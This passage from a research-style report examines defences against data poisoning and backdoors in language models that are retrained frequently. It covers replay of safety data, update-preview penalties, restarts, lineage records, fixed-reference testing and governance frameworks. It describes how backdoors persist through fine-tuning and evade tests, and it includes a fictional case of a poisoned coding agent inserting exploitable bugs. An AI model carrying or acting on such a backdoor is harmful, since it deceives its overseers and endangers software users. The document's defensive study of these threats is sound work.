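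A filter that removes 99.9% of poison forces the attacker to plant a thousand times as much to get the same amount through, although the paper presents the calculation as showing a weakness of filters. A more serious problem is that the filter may catch less than 99.9% of poison written specifically to get past it, which is why the paper recommends that developers keep the details of their filters secret. The calculation also assumes that the filter never removes clean text. If it wrongly removed 1% of that text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

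A developer can limit how many documents it accepts from each contributor, but the limit should cover all rounds combined. If the limit is ten documents per website in each round, an attacker with one website can place 250 documents in 25 rounds. That takes more than six years at one release every three months, but only about five days at Cursor's fastest pace. If the limit is ten documents per website across all rounds, the attacker needs 25 websites.

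The best support for such limits is theoretical. The guarantees by Bose and colleagues, described in the previous section, bound the damage an attacker can do with a fixed share of the data. However, limits also exclude good data from honest people who contribute a lot, and an attacker can get around them by opening more accounts or websites.

A developer can also delay training on new data for a few weeks, which gives people time to discover a hacked website or a ring of fake accounts before the model learns from it. The closest measured result comes from Wang and Feizi's voting scheme, in which older models can outvote those trained on recent data. Delay works poorly for a system like Cursor's, which needs reactions to the current checkpoint, and it doesn't help against poison that nobody discovers in the meantime.

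### Preserving refusals with trusted data

Mixing trusted examples into each update can preserve behaviour that the developer wants to keep. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods for reducing forgetting could preserve a language model's refusals of harmful requests. They trained a version of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights to refuse such requests, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or code, with harmful requests and answers making up 10% of the data.

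Their preferred method, dark experience replay (DER), stores some of the safety examples along with the safe model's logits, the raw scores from which it calculates the probability of each possible next word. During fine-tuning, it minimises:

error on the new data + λ × average of ‖new logits − stored logits‖²

The average is over the stored examples, and λ sets how strongly the method holds the model to its old answers. The number of stored examples was 5% of the size of the new dataset, which came to 250 for mathematics.

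The table compares DER with ordinary fine-tuning and two other methods. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to the safe model's. Lisa alternates between training on safe answers and training on the new task. The first two columns give the range over the three tasks, and the last column covers only mathematics.

| Method | Harmful requests answered, 10% harmful data | Safe requests refused, 10% harmful data | Harmful requests answered, 30% harmful data |
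|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7–86.9% | 0.9–1.3% | 84.8% |
| DER | 1.7–5.9% | 8.9–16.1% | 4.8% |
| LwF | 2.1–4.3% | 1.4–3.0% | 59.9% |
| Lisa | 1.2–6.6% | 8.5–23.5% | 7.1% |

The paper concludes that DER outperforms the alternatives. The tests with more than 10% harmful data support this better than those at 10%, where all three methods let through about 3% of harmful requests on average. DER still worked with more harmful data, whereas LwF had already failed at 20%, when the model answered 55.6% of harmful requests. LwF's results at 10% also need checking because they are identical to the paper's results for clean data on all three tasks, which could be a copying error.

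DER's main drawback is that the model refuses more safe requests. The test used safe requests chosen to look harmful, so the refusal rate would probably be lower in ordinary use. DER also slightly reduced the share of mathematics problems the model solved, from 22.4% to 20.8%.

The study covers a single round of fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the protection would last through ten. It also didn't test backdoors. Its "attack success rate" is the share of harmful requests the model answers, and those requests contain no trigger. A model could pass this test and still comply whenever a trigger appears.

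The starting model also has to be clean. DER keeps the new model's behaviour close to the old one's, so it may also preserve a backdoor, as replay did in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

### Previewing each update

Lee and colleagues developed a defence against poisoning that stays dormant until harmless fine-tuning activates it. To hide the poison, an attacker has to make the released model give safe answers, and the defence uses those answers as a reference.

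Before fine-tuning, the developer collects 50 harmful requests, the released model's response to each, and a harmless version of each request. At every training step, the defence calculates roughly what the next update would do to the model. It then adds a penalty for each example:

max(0, E(previewed) − E(released)) + max(0, E′(released) − E′(previewed))

E is the model's error at reproducing the original safe response to the harmful request, and E′ is its error at giving the same response to the harmless version. The first part penalises updates that make the safe response less likely, and the second penalises updates that make the model refuse, or repeat the same action, when the request is harmless. If an update does neither, the penalty is zero.

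The researchers tested the defence over three consecutive clean fine-tuning stages, using a Qwen model with 4 billion weights that an attacker had poisoned once before release. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered after each stage.

| Stage | No defence | Lisa | Lee and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.5% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Medical questions | 64.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
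| Code | 73.0% | 23.0% | 1.5% |

Tests that cover only one round can miss later failures. Lisa looked effective after the first two stages but let through almost a quarter of harmful requests after the third.

Another defence, SafeDelta, blocked harmful answers at least as well as the new one in all three stages, but it made the model refuse 14–18% of safe requests, compared with 2–6% under the new defence. The new defence's main advantage is therefore that it interferes less with ordinary use.

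The defence also worked on agents, though less completely. Fine-tuning on harmless data led to harmful actions in 65–94% of tests without it and 0–14% with it, depending on the model. A training step took up to 17% longer than with the other defences.

This method is known to fail when the reference examples are bad. For one agent that works from screenshots, replacing a quarter of the examples with harmful ones raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 21%, and replacing half raised it to 49%. A developer could include harmful examples by accident, because the responses come from a model that may be poisoned. When the researchers used another model to check the responses collected from that agent, it classified only 78% of them as safe.

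The experiment's three stages are closer to repeated retraining than the single stage in *Unforgotten Safety*, but its largest model had 8 billion weights. The results are good evidence that the defence can keep one dose of poison dormant for a few stages. They don't show what would happen if new poison arrived at every stage, because the attacker added none after release.

### Removing a backdoor or starting again

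A developer who knows what a backdoor does can train the model against it. About 100 counterexamples greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Without that knowledge, removing a backdoor is less reliable. When Jin and colleagues removed inactive neurons, the model lost much of its accuracy, and further training on clean data partly revived the backdoor.

Lee and colleagues also tried their defence on models with a triggered backdoor that was already active at release. After ordinary fine-tuning, 64–75% of harmful requests succeeded, but only 0–6% did with the defence. This is a very good result, but the paper doesn't specify whether the test requests or the reference examples contained the trigger, so it is weak evidence about triggers the developer doesn't know.

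With periodic restarts, a developer can limit a backdoor without finding it, by discarding the current weights every few rounds and going back to a trusted checkpoint. In the earlier worked example, the backdoor crossed its threshold in the fifth round, so restarting after every fourth round would keep it below the threshold forever. Restarting after every fifth would be one round too late. A real developer doesn't know the retention or the threshold, and so can't calculate how often to restart.

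Restarts also prevented most of the growth in the preference-training experiments by Roe and colleagues. But a restart discards useful learning, and if the developer recovers it by training on the stored data again, any poison in that data returns too. The trusted checkpoint could also contain a backdoor from before the first round, and every restart would then restore it.

### Keeping the model away from its own training data

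The simplest way to reduce feedback gain is to stop training on the model's outputs, which brings the reproduction factor R down to zero.

Few developers could completely avoid training on model-generated data, because RL depends on the model's own attempts and many companies rely on synthetic data for fine-tuning. Banerjee and Aarne propose a compromise in which the developer records which model wrote each synthetic example and, because of the risk of subliminal learning, examines data from the model in training especially carefully.

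A developer can generate training data with a model from another family, which should block most subliminal learning but not Phantom Transfer. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that can detect the data that causes either one. Web pages are another gap, since many of them contain unlabeled text from AI models.

A developer can use independent graders to address the part of the feedback that comes through rewards. The clearest measurement is in *Alignment Tampering*, where independent reward models favoured the bias much less often than reward models trained on the biased model's answers, though some still favoured it in up to 30% of pairs.

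A developer can get an independent grader by paying people to rate answers or by using another company's model. Banerjee and Aarne similarly suggest that governments could buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. However, models from different companies may have learned from the same poisoned web pages, so they could share a flaw.

A clean validation set has a similar purpose and can also fail. Koh and colleagues found that an attacker's rule passed such a test because it came bundled with a useful edit. Testing each edit separately would have caught some of these cases but would have required many more tests. Separate testing isn't practical for an update to a model's weights, which can't be split neatly into individual edits.

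A developer can also watch for a weakening filter by planting known bad examples in the data, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing. If a filter catches 95% of the canaries in one round and 85% ten rounds later, it has weakened. The developer has to use the same canaries each time for the two figures to be comparable, and the canaries can only represent kinds of poison the developer already knows about.

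### A flaw found after two weeks

All of these measures can fail, so it matters how quickly a developer notices a flaw. A flaw found after two weeks has passed through about 67 checkpoints if the developer produces a new one every five hours, but would probably still be in the first model if new models come every three months.

What has happened to the backdoor by then depends on the bracket in the formula. Suppose that the attacker adds no more poison after the first dose:

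- With a bracket of 0.9, less than a thousandth of the original strength remains. The current checkpoint looks clean, although earlier ones may have harmed users.
- With a bracket of 0.98, about a quarter remains.
- With a bracket of 1.1, the formula multiplies the strength by almost 600, so the attack success rate would have reached its maximum long before the discovery.

Nobody has measured these values in a production system, and a constant bracket over 67 rounds is unlikely. But the example shows why testing only the latest checkpoint isn't enough to understand an incident.

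Two weeks may also be optimistic. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in which a company takes nine months to discover that its coding agent has been adding exploitable bugs. With a new checkpoint every five hours, that is about 1,300 checkpoints. In their scenario, organisations have to treat all the software they updated in that time as compromised, and repairing the model would not fix that software.

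A developer who has saved every checkpoint and knows the trigger can quickly find the first checkpoint with the backdoor. Testing the middle checkpoint shows which half to search next, so searching 67 checkpoints takes at most seven tests. This assumes that the backdoor stays detectable once it has appeared.

However, the search finds the first checkpoint in which the backdoor *works*, which may come well after the first dose of poison. In the worked example, a developer who rolls back to round 4 gets a model that passes the test but is just below the threshold, so one more dose brings the backdoor back.

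### Rolling back more than the weights

Even restoring a checkpoint from before the poisoning began doesn't guarantee a clean recovery. Suppose poisoned data enters in round 10 and the developer discovers it in round 77. In round 40, the developer trained a new reward model on users' choices between the model's answers. In round 60, another team trained a smaller model on some of those answers.

Restoring the checkpoint from round 9 gives the developer clean weights. But if training resumes on the stored data, the model learns the backdoor again. If the developer removes the original poison but keeps the reward model from round 40, RL may reward the planted behaviour. The smaller model stays in use throughout, because restoring its parent doesn't change it. (OpenAI had a mild version of this problem with the goblins, when the next model was already in training before anyone found the cause.)

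A full recovery therefore needs lineage records, which show what each model, dataset and grader came from and what it was used for next. Banerjee and Aarne recommend many of the records in the first two rows of this table. The other two rows follow from the example above.

| Item | What the developer needs to know about it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Its parent, training data, settings and random seeds, the reward model and filters used, and its test results |
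| Training example | Its source, contributor and collection date, any later changes, and which model wrote or labelled it |
| Reward model, filter or test set | The data and models that went into it |
| Released model | Every successor, smaller model or dataset made from its weights or outputs |

With these records, the developer can start from one bad example and trace everything it could have affected. The records must be hard to alter, or an attacker with inside access could erase the evidence. Banerjee and Aarne suggest signing checkpoints cryptographically and keeping training data in storage that nobody can overwrite.

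Saving checkpoints takes a lot of storage. Banerjee and Aarne expect serious bottlenecks from their most thorough option, which saves the weights and other details at every training step. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up about 2 terabytes. Saving one checkpoint per round for 67 rounds would take about 134 terabytes, and saving the weights at each of 600 steps in a single RL run would take about 1,200 terabytes. A developer could save fewer checkpoints and recreate the missing steps, but rerunning training usually doesn't give exactly the same result.

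Lineage records also mark too much as suspect. In continual learning, every checkpoint descends from all the earlier ones, so one bad example in round 10 makes all 67 later checkpoints suspect, along with any data they helped produce. The developer may have to discard two weeks of learning because of a few hundred documents. Tracing a behaviour back to the examples that caused it could narrow down what is suspect, but Banerjee and Aarne list that as an open problem even when the developer knows which behaviour to look for.

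A developer can stop a suspect model from adding more training data. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the research jobs in which the company's models produce output, including jobs that generate or process training data. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The developer still has to find and remove the data a poisoned model has already produced, which is harder than stopping the model.

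### Comparing checkpoints with a fixed reference

A developer who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss a slow change. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful test requests, and each round raises that rate by half a percentage point. After 67 rounds, the rate is 38.5%, though each checkpoint differs from the previous one by only half a point.

Random variation makes gradual change even harder to detect when a developer compares each checkpoint only with the previous one. With 1,000 test requests per checkpoint, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a true change of half a point per round is hard to distinguish from noise. If the developer instead compares every checkpoint with the first, the gap grows to 2.5 points by the fifth round, more than twice the standard error, and should be noticeable. Hu and Duan's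 task-to-task check can miss gradual change for the same reason.

Lee and colleagues' defence measures every change against the released model, so its reference is fixed. They also tested a version that collects new reference examples at the start of each stage. After the third stage, the version with new examples answered 4.5% of harmful requests, and the version with the original examples answered 1.5%. The difference is only six requests out of 200, so the researchers reasonably call the two versions comparable. You would expect a difference in this direction if a moving reference slowly comes to include the drift, but three stages are too few to tell.

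A fixed reference has drawbacks. A model that keeps learning is supposed to change, so its gap from the reference will grow even without poisoning, and someone has to decide which changes are acceptable. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, 67 tests will produce at least one about three quarters of the time.

More importantly, a fixed reference can't reveal a trigger that none of the test requests contains. Developers can't test every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of just three tokens.

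Banerjee and Aarne therefore conclude that tests of a model's answers are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. They recommend also examining the weights and internal activity of every checkpoint, because this can often detect backdoors that ordinary tests miss. This is expensive for a large model, and an attacker can design a backdoor to evade a known method. A developer who releases checkpoints at Cursor's pace would also have to examine each one within hours or release it before the examination was complete.

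### What safety documents require for frequent updates

OpenAI's rules for updated models depend mainly on time and on signs of greater risk. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its published safety report if it has reason to believe that its original judgment of acceptable risk no longer holds. Such reasons could include a serious incident or further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities.

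OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Between full assessments, it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model.

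These rules suit a company that releases a new model every few months. A developer who applied the six-month schedule to a five-hour loop would produce nearly 900 checkpoints between decisions. The other triggers would probably not help with a backdoor, because it may not change the capabilities that a developer measures. It would prompt a new assessment only after somebody found it or it caused an incident.

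OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are rigorous arguments backed by evidence. If every round of a fast retraining loop counted as continuing a run, the developer would need about five sets of documents a day and would have to automate most of the process.

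In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. A model that learns from its users goes through these stages repeatedly. Data from the public release goes back into training, so a problem at release can return at the research stage of the next round.

Banerjee and Aarne want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards covering data provenance, model versions and approval before deployment. More than one person would have to approve a new model, and the developer would regularly check that the deployed weights match the approved ones by comparing their hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. They acknowledge that this is much harder during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no stable hash. A matching hash would also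 show only that the deployed model is the approved one, so the check would miss a backdoor that the approved model had already learned from poisoned data.
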